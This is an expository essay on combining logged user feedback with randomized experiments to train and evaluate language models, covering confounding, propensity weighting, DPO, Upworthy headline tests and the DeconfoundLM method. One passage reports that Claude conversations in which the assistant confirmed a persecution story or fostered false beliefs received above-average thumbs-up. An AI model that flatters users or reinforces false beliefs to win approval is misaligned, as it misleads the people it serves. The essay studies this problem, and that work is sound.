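# Combining logged human feedback with new randomized experiments in language model alignment

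## What a feedback log records and what randomization adds

A feedback log is a record of what people asked a language model, what the model answered and how they reacted. The reaction may be a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, a vote between two answers, or a complaint typed into the next message. Companies use such logs to judge how well a model serves its users and to train its successor, so the logs are an input to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications, but human feedback remains central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude.

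Logs are large and cost little to collect, but nobody designed them as experiments. The deployed model determined which answers could appear, and users decided what to ask, which model to use and whether to react. A randomized trial removes some of these choices by assigning users a model or response at random. Trials disrupt the service for their participants, so companies keep them small. Medicine has long had both kinds of data, in patient registries and clinical trials, and much of the statistical theory for combining them comes from there. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) traces one method, a control group made up partly of trial patients and partly of patients in ordinary care, to a 1976 proposal.

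### How human feedback trains a model

A user or researcher supplies a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. Formally, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability, π(y | x), to each possible response to a prompt. The logging policy is the policy that produced the responses in a log. The target policy, often a newer model, is the policy whose value we want to know or improve.

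*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then have it produce two responses to each prompt and ask people which one they prefer. Pairwise labels are popular because comparing two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. Developers next train a separate network, the reward model, to predict these preferences by giving each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Finally, they use reinforcement learning to shift the language model, now called the policy, toward responses with high scores.

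The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 higher than another wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%. Training finds the scores that make the labels in the data most probable by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winner of a pair and y_l is the loser. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of the predictions. A developer can therefore learn from comparisons which answer people prefer and how strongly, but not whether either answer is good.

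In the reinforcement learning phase, the policy maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, has no separate reward model. It replaces the reward with β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), where π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

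With or without a reward model, the training loss averages over the comparisons in the dataset and has no term for how they were collected. This does little harm when the developer has drawn the prompts, sampled the responses and paid the labelers. A feedback log is collected differently and can mislead in four ways. The logging policy may never have produced some of the responses being evaluated. Users may have chosen the model or the prompt. Only some users reacted. The recorded reaction may not be the outcome of interest. The second problem, user choice, needs the most formal apparatus, which also serves for the other three.

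### Users who choose the model or the prompt

Suppose half of a population of users are experts and half are beginners. Experts approve of model A's answers 80% of the time and model B's 70% of the time. Beginners approve of A's answers 50% of the time and B's 40% of the time. A's approval rate is therefore 10 points higher in both groups. If everyone used A, the overall approval rate would be 65%, and if everyone used B, it would be 55%.

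But people pick for themselves. Of the beginners 90% choose A, which might be the free default, and of the experts 90% choose B, which might have a name among professionals. A log of 1,000 users then looks like this:

| Users | Chose A | Approved A | Chose B | Approved B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 experts | 50 | 40 | 450 | 315 |
| 500 beginners | 450 | 225 | 50 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 265 (53%) | 500 | 335 (67%) |

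B leads by 14 points in the log although it is the worse model for every kind of user in it, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens because most of the users who judged A in the table are beginners, who approve less of everything, while most of those who judged B are experts. Collecting more of the same data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. With a million users, the statistical margin around the 14-point lead would be about 0.2 points, but B would still wrongly appear better.

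*The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) sets out much of the vocabulary for this problem. Each user has two potential outcomes, Y(A) and Y(B), which are the judgments the user would pass on model A and model B. The causal effect is the difference between them. Nobody observes this difference for any single user because each user gets only one model, so estimating causal effects is in a sense a missing-data problem. The goal is to estimate the average effect over the population, E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)], which here is 65 minus 55. The raw log instead gives the average of Y(A) among people who chose A minus the average of Y(B) among people who chose B, which here is 53 minus 67. The two results differ because expertise is a confounder, a factor that influences both which response a user sees and how the user judges it.

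Realistic confounders are easy to find. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives two examples. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summary highly, and the difficulty of a code repository may affect both which assistant a programmer chooses and whether the resulting patch works. The problem remains with a single model if users write their own prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the prompt and the pair of responses together as the treatment, and the preference label as the outcome. In its example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. A reward model fitted to those labels may well learn to score jargon highly, even in answers to patients.

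If the log records who is an expert, there is a repair. It runs through the propensity, the probability e(x) that a user with recorded characteristics x gets model A. In the example e(x) is 0.1 for experts and 0.9 for beginners. Inverse propensity weighting divides each judgment by the probability that it had of appearing in the log:

gap = (1/N) Σᵢ [ ZᵢYᵢ / e(xᵢ) − (1 − Zᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(xᵢ)) ]

Zᵢ is 1 if user i chose A and 0 if the user chose B, and Yᵢ is 1 if the user approved. We divide each group's approvals by the probability that its members chose that model. For model A, the 40 approvals from experts count as 40/0.1 = 400 and the 225 from beginners as 225/0.9 = 250, for a total of 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. For model B, the total is 315/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 350 + 200 = 550, or 55%. The 50 experts who chose A now represent all 500, and the estimates match the true approval rates. Rosenbaum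 and Rubin proved that adjusting for the probability of choosing A, given a user's recorded characteristics, removes all the bias due to those characteristics, however many there are.

Inverse propensity weighting does not correct for user differences that the log doesn't record. It assumes unconfoundedness, meaning that among users with the same x, the choice of model is unrelated to how they would judge either model. Without the column for user type, this assumption fails. The log then shows only that 500 of 1,000 users chose A, so the estimated propensity is 0.5 for everyone. The formula gives 265/0.5 = 530 approvals for A and 335/0.5 = 670 for B, or 53% and 67%, the same as the raw approval rates.

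No formula can recover the gap between A and B from this log if it omits user types. Imagine another population with no split between experts and beginners, where everyone chooses a model by tossing a coin and approves of A 53% of the time and of B 67% of the time. Without user types, its log would be indistinguishable from the one above, yet A is 14 points worse than B in this population and 10 points better in the original one. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind available would settle its value. Colnet and colleagues define this as the requirement that any two worlds that fit the assumptions and generate the same data also give the same answer. These two populations generate the same data but have different gaps, so the gap is not identified.

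This leaves a wide range of possible approval rates for each model. Half the users tried A, and 53% of them approved. Anywhere from none to all of the other half might have approved of A, so its true rate could lie between 26.5% and 76.5%. By the same reasoning, B's true rate could lie between 33.5% and 83.5%. The gap between the models could therefore range from 57 percentage points in B's favor to 43 in A's.

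### Responses the logging policy never produced

Weighting also requires overlap, which reinforcement learning calls coverage. Whatever the target policy would produce must also have had a real chance of appearing in the log. Suppose that no expert ever chooses A. The propensity for experts is then zero, the log holds no expert judgments of A to scale up, and the sum for A contains only the beginners' 250. The formula returns 25% for a model whose true rate is 65%, even though the log now records every user's type.

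With two models and two kinds of user, overlap is easy to check. With text, literal overlap is nearly impossible, since a new model will mostly write responses that the old one never wrote. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a dataset holds only a small subset of the possible prompts and responses, and that often at most one user has scored each. Predicting reactions to new text therefore requires assuming that a limited set of features, such as length, tone or factual accuracy, accounts for people's preferences, and that these features have appeared in all their combinations. This weaker kind of overlap can fail too. For example, if work-related prompts always drew formal answers, no amount of logged data would separate a liking for formality from a liking for the topic.

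Training methods partly protect against this. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty on drifting from the starting model matters because it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The problem also arises in DPO, which assumes that the compared responses came from the starting model. Developers who reuse a public dataset often do not have the model that wrote its responses. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the starting model on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it.

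### Users who do not react

In practice hardly any users leave a judgment, although the discussion so far has assumed that all of them do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversational turns (0.6%), and these ratings came from 2% of the conversations. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a somewhat higher rate for a public web tool that reviews research papers with AI, whose users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw (2.5%).

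If a random 0.6% of a million turns received feedback, the resulting 6,000 judgments would be enough to estimate an average. The problem is selection into feedback. Users who leave feedback differ from those who do not, often in the very thing being measured. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) formalizes this problem. Let Y be 1 if a person would find the answer satisfactory, and let R be 1 if the person leaves feedback. The average of the ratings estimates E[Y | R = 1], the satisfaction of people who leave feedback, and not E[Y], the satisfaction of everybody.

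The approval rate among clicks can differ greatly from the share of users who are satisfied. Suppose model A satisfies 65% of its users, and 2% of the satisfied users and 6% of the dissatisfied ones click a button. Then 1.3% of all users click thumbs-up and 2.1% click thumbs-down, so the approval rate among clicks is 38%. A model that satisfied 38% of its users would produce the same counts if every user, satisfied or not, clicked with probability 3.4%. The satisfaction rate is again not identified, because we don't know how reaction rates depend on satisfaction.

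Morandi and Viswanathan found errors of this order in a simulation. They treated GPT-4's quality scores for a public dataset as the truth, hid most of them according to reaction rates that varied by topic and satisfaction, and averaged the rest. That average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical corrections that used only weak assumptions about the reaction rates were still off by 22 to 33 points. Because they designed the selection themselves, these figures illustrate how large the bias can get but don't measure it in any given product. The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. On the paper-review tool, upvotes outnumbered downvotes by 407 to 283, but nobody can tell from those counts whether the comments were good or the annoyed readers had simply left.

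### Reactions that are not the outcome

Even a complete set of reactions may measure the wrong thing. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated, looking for those with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as ones in which the assistant confirms a persecution story or writes every message in a user's romance. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. The share was also above average when the transcript indicated that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or moral verdicts, and these users often voiced regret. People can only mark down harms they have noticed, which is reason enough not to equate a thumbs-up with a benefit. The finding does not establish that people prefer to be misled, because the ratings apply to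 whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

A click may also have more than one meaning. The paper-review tool has a button to mark a comment as resolved, and users pressed it on 24% of the comments they had upvoted and 41% of those they had downvoted. The likely explanation, according to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, is that people press the button to dismiss unwelcome comments as well as to show that they have fixed something.

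The meaning of feedback labels also shifts over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The analysis includes only pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. The same voters became harsher on the same pairs. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Old approval labels therefore don't mean the same thing as new ones, while old comparisons have kept their meaning somewhat better, which favors the pairwise labels used by the Bradley-Terry model. A company that compared approval of A logged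 in 2023 with approval of B logged in 2024 would underrate B, because users had become harsher by then.

### What chance assignment repairs

Now give 400 users model A and 400 users model B by lot, and record whether each of them approves. The lot ignores expertise, so each group is about half experts and half beginners, and the plain difference between the two approval rates is an unbiased estimate of the 10-point gap. Its 95% margin of error is

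1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/400 + 0.55 × 0.45/400) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 points. In 95 of 100 such trials the measured gap will lie between roughly 3 and 17 points. The log, at any size, put it at minus 14.

Rosenbaum and Rubin name two properties of random assignment that matter here. The propensity is known because the experimenter set it (to 0.5 in this case), whereas in a log the analyst must nearly always estimate it. Every user also has a chance of getting each model, so overlap between users and models holds by design. Random assignment is so valuable because it works even for confounders that nobody recorded or thought of.

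Roughly one trial in six of this size would fail to rule out a tie at the usual 95% level, and narrowing the margin of error to 1 point would take about 18,000 users per model. A log with user types is less informative than its size suggests, because the few experts who chose A and the few beginners who chose B each carry a weight of 10, and a handful of them can swing the result. With the propensities of the example, plain inverse propensity weighting needs about 5,600 log entries to match the precision of these 800 randomized users. Analysts can do better by combining the weights with a reward model, in what statisticians call a doubly robust estimator, but only if the log contains the confounders.

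Randomly assigning models removes the bias from who chose which model. It also provides data on responses that the logging policy never gave, provided the trial serves the new model. It does not make a thumbs-up a measure of welfare, and it does not correct for users who give no feedback. Suppose the trial collects thumbs instead of asking everyone, and 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users react, as before. The approval rates are then 38% for A and 29% for B. Both are far too low, though the gap between them happens to be about right. If B's failures provoke fewer reactions, so that only 2% of its dissatisfied users react, B's approval rate becomes 55% and B appears to beat A by 17 points, even though the trial was properly randomized.

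Many real datasets combine features of a log and a randomized trial, and Chatbot Arena is the best known. The site draws the two models at random, but visitors write the prompts. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which uses about 128,000 of the site's comparisons, points out that the data also reflect visitors' decisions to use the site and to vote. Chen and colleagues mention that the site changes how often it draws each model as models come and go. Voters grew harsher over the same period, so a model served mostly in 2024 faced harsher voters than one served mostly in 2023. The draw is fair within a month, but calendar time confounds comparisons across months, at least for absolute verdicts.

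The results also depend on who takes part. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on the French government's model comparison site, notes that its volunteers lean toward people already interested in AI, and that visitors to such sites may write short prompts to test a model rather than to get something done. A trial has the same weakness if its participants are unusual. In the example, this would not change the result, because A is better by 10 points for everyone. Suppose instead that beginners preferred A by 20 points and experts were indifferent. The gap in the whole population would still be 10 points, but a trial with 80% experts would measure 4.

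Unlike the small trial, the log covers the real users. If it shows that half of them are beginners, an analyst can use a transport formula to reweight the trial to match. Colnet and colleagues note that the trial can also expose and correct confounding in the observational data, and that combining the two can give more precise estimates than the trial alone. The gain in precision depends on the case. Adjusting the 800-user trial for user type shrinks its margin of error only from 6.8 points to 6.4.

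Pooling the two datasets does not solve the problem. Adding the 800 randomized users to a log of 10,000 still leaves B ahead by 12 points. In the setting Jin and Syrgkanis study, developers can rerun each model on stored prompts to see what it would have answered, a step known as replay. They prove that, under their assumptions, a randomized trial and replay are together enough to identify how good each model is, so a valid comparison does not need the log. The log can still reduce the error of the estimate, though no single way of using it was best throughout their tests. In settings without replay, or without a trial that covers the right users, the estimate has to rely more on the log and on assumptions that the data cannot fully check.

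## News headlines learned from logs and from A/B tests

One way to measure what logged data lack is to remove the randomized comparisons from a large trial and train a model on the remaining data. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) does this with news headlines. Headlines are shorter than chatbot answers, and a click is cruder feedback than a vote between two answers, but both kinds of data record a reader's reaction to a text.

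### The headline tests

The headlines come from Upworthy, a US media site. Its editors wrote several "packages" for each article, usually a headline with an image, and ran an A/B test that assigned each visitor at random to one package and counted the clicks. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 such tests from 2013 to 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The records cover 150,817 packages and 538 million assignments, of which about 1.5% led to a click.

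Packages in the same test share an article, a period and an audience, so any difference in their click rates comes from the packages or from chance. Click rates from different tests can also differ because the article, period and audience differ. For example, Upworthy staff told Matias and colleagues that a popular piece about a celebrity could fill that day's test with the celebrity's fans.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) gives an example from the archive. Two headlines for the same article said that Batman has a mental illness. The one that called him only "this superhero" drew clicks from 1.20% of visitors, and the one that named him and ended with a question drew 0.27%. A log with only the second headline would not show whether the headline was weak or the article dull.

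Loghmani kept the tests in which only the headline varied and formed every pair of headlines whose click rates differed significantly at the 5% level. This gave 24,842 pairs for training and 8,387 for the final test. To imitate a log, Loghmani kept only one randomly chosen package from each test in the training data. Language models from the open Pythia family turned each headline, with the article's opening and its date, into a list of numbers. A final layer learned either to predict the winner of a pair, using the randomized data, or to predict the click rate of a single headline, using the imitation log.

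Both versions then ranked the same held-out pairs. For Pythia-12B, the largest model, the AUC was 0.82 after training on randomized data and 0.74 after training on the imitation log. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Training on the imitation log therefore gave three quarters of the improvement over guessing that training on randomized data gave. The gap between the two AUCs was about the same across model sizes.

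### What the gap measures

The missing 0.08 cannot be attributed to confounding alone, because the model trained on the imitation log also had much less data, only 7,285 of the 27,745 training packages (about 26%). Jung and An measured the effect of a similar reduction when all the data are randomized. Training on a random quarter of the tests cut the accuracy of their best pairwise method, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, from 86.5% to 77.8% of pairs. A simpler classifier on fixed sentence embeddings fell only from 74.7% to 73.6%. Loghmani's models resemble the simpler classifier because only their final layer is trained, but they have many more inputs to fit. Sample size could therefore account for a small part of the gap or for most of it. Training Pythia-12B on randomized pairs from a quarter of the packages would help separate the effect of sample size from that of confounding.

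Discarding the other headlines also removes the comparison within each article. Jung and An write the click rate of headline j in test i as

r_ij = σ(α_i + ℓ(h_ij))

where α_i is the appeal of the article, ℓ(h_ij) is the contribution of the headline, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. With two headlines per article, α_i drops out of the difference between their log-odds. With one headline per article, any value of ℓ fits any click rate, because α_i can make up the difference. The headline's contribution is then not identified without a further assumption about how appeal varies across articles.

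If an article's appeal is unrelated to its headline's wording, it only adds noise. But if serious articles get sober headlines and few clicks, a model trained on the log will learn that sober wording reduces clicks. Only the second problem is confounding, and the AUC gap combines the effects of both.

A real log could be worse than this simulated one. Loghmani chose the surviving headline at random, whereas Upworthy's editors looked at the test results and usually published a strong performer. A log of published headlines would therefore contain few weak ones, which is a failure of overlap.

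According to Matias (2024), 22% of the archive's A/B tests, from June 2013 to January 2014, were probably not truly random. The likely cause is a web cache that served everybody the same package until it refreshed, then served the next one. Jung and An drop these tests, but the filters Loghmani lists do not. The effect on results is probably small, because seven research teams checked their published findings after learning of the fault and no finding changed materially.

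### Tuning a model on the log

Each final layer was trained with regularization, which limits how closely it can fit the data. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ pushes the weights closer to zero. Developers usually try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data, which is held back from training. For Pythia-12B, validation error on the imitation log was lowest at λ = 18,000, but the ranking of the randomized pairs was best at λ = 50,000.

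Validation can detect patterns that don't repeat in the held-back part of a log, but it can't detect confounding that does, and confounding usually repeats because the held-back part comes from the same articles, months and audiences as the rest. Suppose a phrase raises clicks by 1 unit but seems to raise them by 2 because it appears mostly on popular topics. With unlimited data and a suitably scaled feature, the fitted weight is 2/(1 + λ), where λ is the regularization strength. Validation selects λ = 0 because a weight of 2 predicts the log best, but recovering the true effect requires λ = 1.

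*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) develops this analogy between confounding and overfitting for linear models. Both add an error to the fitted weights, and the penalty shrinks the error from either source. Janzing asks readers not to cite the result without its strong assumptions, mainly that the confounder pushes the weights in random directions. If a confounder instead hid half of the phrase's effect, the weight would start at 0.5 and every increase in λ would move it further from 1. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) proves that the best penalty for causal purposes is larger than the best one for prediction when the confounding is independent of the causal effect. Without that independence, the best causal penalty can be smaller or even negative, so a developer cannot simply triple the value that validation suggests.

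Loghmani found signs that time was one of the confounders. Click rates at Upworthy drifted from month to month, and at moderate values of λ the model's average predictions closely followed the monthly rates. The correlation was lower at the λ that ranked headlines best. Comparisons within a test seem to hold up better over time. Jung and An trained a classifier on pairs from before June 2013 and tested it on pairs from 2015. It lost 3.3 points of accuracy, but 1.9 of those came from having fewer pairs, and the rest was within noise.

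Part of the difference between 18,000 and 50,000 may have another cause. The validation score measured errors in predicted click rates across articles, while the final test measured rankings within articles. Predicting click rates across articles requires information about which articles are popular, but ranking headlines within an article does not, so the best settings could differ even without confounding.

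The practical remedy for both is to tune on randomized pairs. A company whose trial is too small to train on could still use it to choose λ, because λ is a single number. Without a trial, Loghmani's developer would have settled on 18,000 and had no sign that anything was wrong. Larger models needed stronger penalties. When λ was held fixed, the ranking eventually got worse as the models grew, so a value tuned on a small model does not carry over to a large one.

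### "Happy Monday"

The confounders in the Upworthy data are hard to isolate, so Loghmani also planted one in a set of 33,194 answers from Stack Exchange's academic advice forum, where users vote answers up or down. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the answers posted on a Monday, about 15% of the total. The voters had never seen this greeting, so its true effect on their votes is zero.

A small open model then went through the two usual stages of training. The original model used the greeting in 1.1% of its answers to new questions. Supervised fine-tuning on forum answers raised this to 13.7%, close to the share in the data, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs in which the answer with more votes counted as preferred raised it further to 21.2%, even though no voter had read the greeting.

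Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, or 52% against 48%. The DPO formula explains why such a small preference had a large effect. A win rate of 52% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(958/887) ≈ 0.077. DPO's reward is β times a log-ratio of probabilities, and Loghmani used β = 0.1, so the log-ratio must be about 0.77, which multiplies the odds of the greeting by e^0.77 ≈ 2.2. Starting from 13.7%, that predicts a share of 26% if training runs to completion and nothing else distinguishes Monday's answers. The observed share was somewhat lower, at 21.2%. A larger β would have kept the greeting's share closer to 13.7%, but the model would also have learned less from every real preference.

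The 52% may be due to chance, since 1,845 coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. Loghmani takes it as a hint of a weekday effect, perhaps because traffic differs by day. Either way, the experiment shows that preference training amplifies a weak, meaningless correlation. Overlap also fails completely, since every Monday answer has the greeting and no other answer does.

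### Subtracting a known confounder

Loghmani's proposed remedy, DeconfoundLM, starts by splitting the recorded outcome y_i into two effects and an error:

y_i = g(T_i, F_i) + h(C_i) + ε_i

T_i is the text, F_i is the other relevant features, and C_i is the recorded confounders. The method estimates h from the log, subtracts it from each outcome, and trains the reward model on the remainder. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual. Loghmani's example is the title of an Airbnb listing. Price affects bookings and is correlated with words such as "affordable", so a model trained on raw bookings would attribute the effect of the low price to the word.

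Other methods train the reward model to ignore such variables, assuming they are unrelated to the true reward. That assumption is reasonable for the length of an answer but not for a price. The workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports that its method scored more than 16% higher than ODIN, one of these other methods, in simulations where the confounder and the text's effect are correlated.

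Estimating h is the difficult step. Attractive homes can charge more, and if the log doesn't record what makes them attractive, a plain regression will understate how much high prices deter guests. Loghmani uses an instrumental variable. An instrument is a variable that shifts the quantity of interest (here the price), is unrelated to the unrecorded causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that quantity. A lodging tax that applies in some districts might qualify. If it raises prices by $10 and bookings fall by 2 percentage points, each dollar costs 0.2 points. In general, for an instrument Z and a price p with a linear effect α,

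α = Cov(Z, y) / Cov(Z, p)

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends the same ratio for reward models, with the model's response in place of the price. An outage that sends some users to a backup model might serve as an instrument for which response they get. But if the outage also slows the service and annoys them, it affects their ratings in a way that doesn't depend on the response. This violates the exclusion condition, and *Bounding Causal Effects with Leaky Instruments* (2024) describes such violations as common in practice and liable to bias the estimates badly. Finding a valid instrument takes knowledge of the field and some creativity, as Sheth, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *IV Co-Scientist*, and a chat log seldom comes with an obvious one.

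### The simulation and its assumptions

Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM on sports headlines with an artificial engagement score, y = s + 0.1p + noise, where s is how positive the headline sounds, a stand-in for its quality, and p is the popularity of its topic. In the "orthogonal" version, p depends on the team in the title: 1 for a West Coast team, 2 for a central one and 3 for an East Coast one, plus noise. In the "entangled" version, p also falls by 10.5 times s, on the assumption that sad events draw crowds. A good method should produce positive headlines without favoring East Coast teams. Each trained model generated 3,000 headlines, and the table gives averages over five training runs.

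| Reward model trained on | Sentiment, orthogonal | East Coast mentions | Sentiment, entangled | East Coast mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 466 | 0.881 | 466 |
| Raw engagement score | 0.727 | 1,190 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| Score, with popularity in the text | 0.802 | 544 | 0.494 | 845 |
| Score, with popularity in the final layer | 0.822 | 499 | 0.521 | 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 531 | 0.850 | 490 |

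Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model scored 0.476 and mentioned East Coast teams 613 times. In the orthogonal version, DeconfoundLM's lead over the model with popularity in its final layer is well within the variation between runs. In the entangled version, DeconfoundLM is far ahead, and every other method trained on the engagement score barely improves on the fine-tuned model.

This happens because substituting the entangled popularity into the score gives s + 0.1 × (−10.5s) = −0.05s, plus the team effect and noise. The simulation cancels the benefit of a positive headline almost exactly, so the benefit cannot be learned from the raw score. DeconfoundLM recovers it by subtracting 0.1p. Loghmani does not name the instrument used to estimate the 0.1, but the team's region would work if headlines about East Coast teams are no more positive than others.

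Yet the simulation hardly needs an instrument. Popularity is recorded and the leftover noise is independent of everything else, so with enough data an ordinary regression on sentiment and popularity would recover both effects. The networks given popularity as an input probably failed because they were trained in a single pass over 10,000 articles. The simulation also makes the effects additive, as DeconfoundLM assumes, but in real click rates they may not be. If a good headline doubles clicks, it adds 1 percentage point to an article that would get 1% and 3 points to one that would get 3%. Subtracting an average for each topic doesn't remove that difference, so the reward model will overrate whatever style is common on popular topics.

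Whether popularity is a confounder depends on why readers come to the site, which the log can't show because it would look the same in either of two cases. If sad events bring readers to the site, popularity is a confounder and subtracting it is right. If sad headlines bring them, popularity is part of the headline's effect, and subtracting it trains the model toward cheerful headlines that gain no readers.

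DeconfoundLM also does not correct for unrecorded confounders. Loghmani rules them out by assuming that the error ε is unrelated to all the recorded variables, including the text. At Upworthy, that would exclude a day's influx of a celebrity's admirers, unless the log identified them. Loghmani did not try the method on the Upworthy data because the month of publication may be more than a confounder, since changes in the editorial staff could have improved the headlines themselves. Loghmani could still have tested the method on the held-out randomized pairs by subtracting each month's average from the click rates in the imitation log, retraining, and checking whether the AUC rose from 0.74. Other estimators use a small trial to correct the log itself.

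## Users who choose the prompts they later judge

At Upworthy, an editor wrote the headlines and each visitor was randomly assigned one. A chatbot user writes the prompt and then judges the answers, so the user's goal can affect both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar believe that earlier work on preference learning had not addressed this kind of confounding. In their main example, some labelers ask a model for assistance and judge how helpful it is, while others try to provoke bad behavior and judge how harmless it is. The resulting log doesn't show, for example, how people who want help would judge the answers to a provocation, which a developer may need to know.

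### How an objective reaches both the prompt and the vote

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The prompt X influences the two responses, Y and Y′. The prompt and each response determine how much the user values that response (the rewards R and R′), and the rewards determine the vote L. The user's objective C affects both the prompt and the rewards. Votes therefore correlate with texts partly because the texts affect the votes and partly because C affects both. Assigning prompts at random would delete the arrow from C to X. Users would still disagree, because C would still affect the rewards, but every type of prompt would get the same mix of users.

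Let L(x; y, y′) be the vote a user would cast on responses y and y′ to prompt x. Three assumptions make its average computable from a log. Consistency means that the recorded vote is the one the user would cast on exactly those texts. The other two are unconfoundedness and overlap, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call positivity, now applied to every combination of a prompt and two responses instead of to a choice between two models. Together they imply

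E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

so the average recorded vote on a set of texts equals the average vote that the whole population would cast on them.

Unconfoundedness fails when users write their own prompts. If the log records each user's objective, a developer can make the assumptions separately for each group of users with the same objective. This makes unconfoundedness more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy, because each group now needs some chance of seeing every combination of texts.

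This is infeasible for whole texts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models process and generate) allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens.

### Overlap in features instead of texts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap only in the features that drive preferences. They sort these into features of the prompt alone, Z^X, such as its topic or the type of task, and features of the response in light of the prompt, Z^T, such as correctness, style or length. Latent sufficiency is the assumption that these features capture everything about the texts that affects the rewards, and latent positivity, or latent overlap, is the assumption that every combination of them can occur. With consistency and unconfoundedness, these give

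E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z′^T = z′^T]

A developer can then predict the vote on a new pair of responses from the votes on old pairs with the same features.

The features of the prompt matter even though both responses share it, because the type of task can determine which response wins. For example, the best summary is usually shorter than the best story. If the type of task only added the same amount to both rewards, it would cancel out, as an article's appeal did in Jung and An's comparison of headlines.

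A longer list of features is more likely to be sufficient, but it makes overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no features of the prompt and ten of each response already make 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. Even a long list can leave out something that matters. *compar:IA* mentions that users may favor a model that responds quickly, and no list of textual features includes speed. A reward model also has to learn the features from the votes, and it may learn length or formatting when users cared about something that tends to accompany them.

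To measure how much weak overlap harms a reward model, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined an artificial reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction following, and the response with the higher reward won each pair. They then drew training sets of 15,000 pairs that varied in how strongly a lead on one quality correlated with a lead on the other. The reward model, a small network on top of a frozen Llama-3-8B, was trained on the texts and the winners but not the scores. They tested it on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and separately only on pairs in which the more truthful response was worse at following instructions.

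| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The row for 0.6 is the realistic one, since the correlation between the two qualities in the full dataset is 0.63. In that row, accuracy falls from 67.8% to 59.7% when the correlation breaks. Poor overlap explains only part of this 8-point drop. Opposed pairs are harder in any case because the two qualities partly offset each other, and even a model trained on uncorrelated data loses 4.8 points on them. Comparing rows within the last column shows the effect of poor overlap more clearly. Relative to uncorrelated training data, a correlation of 0.6 lowers accuracy by 4.8 points and one of 0.9 lowers it by 6.7.

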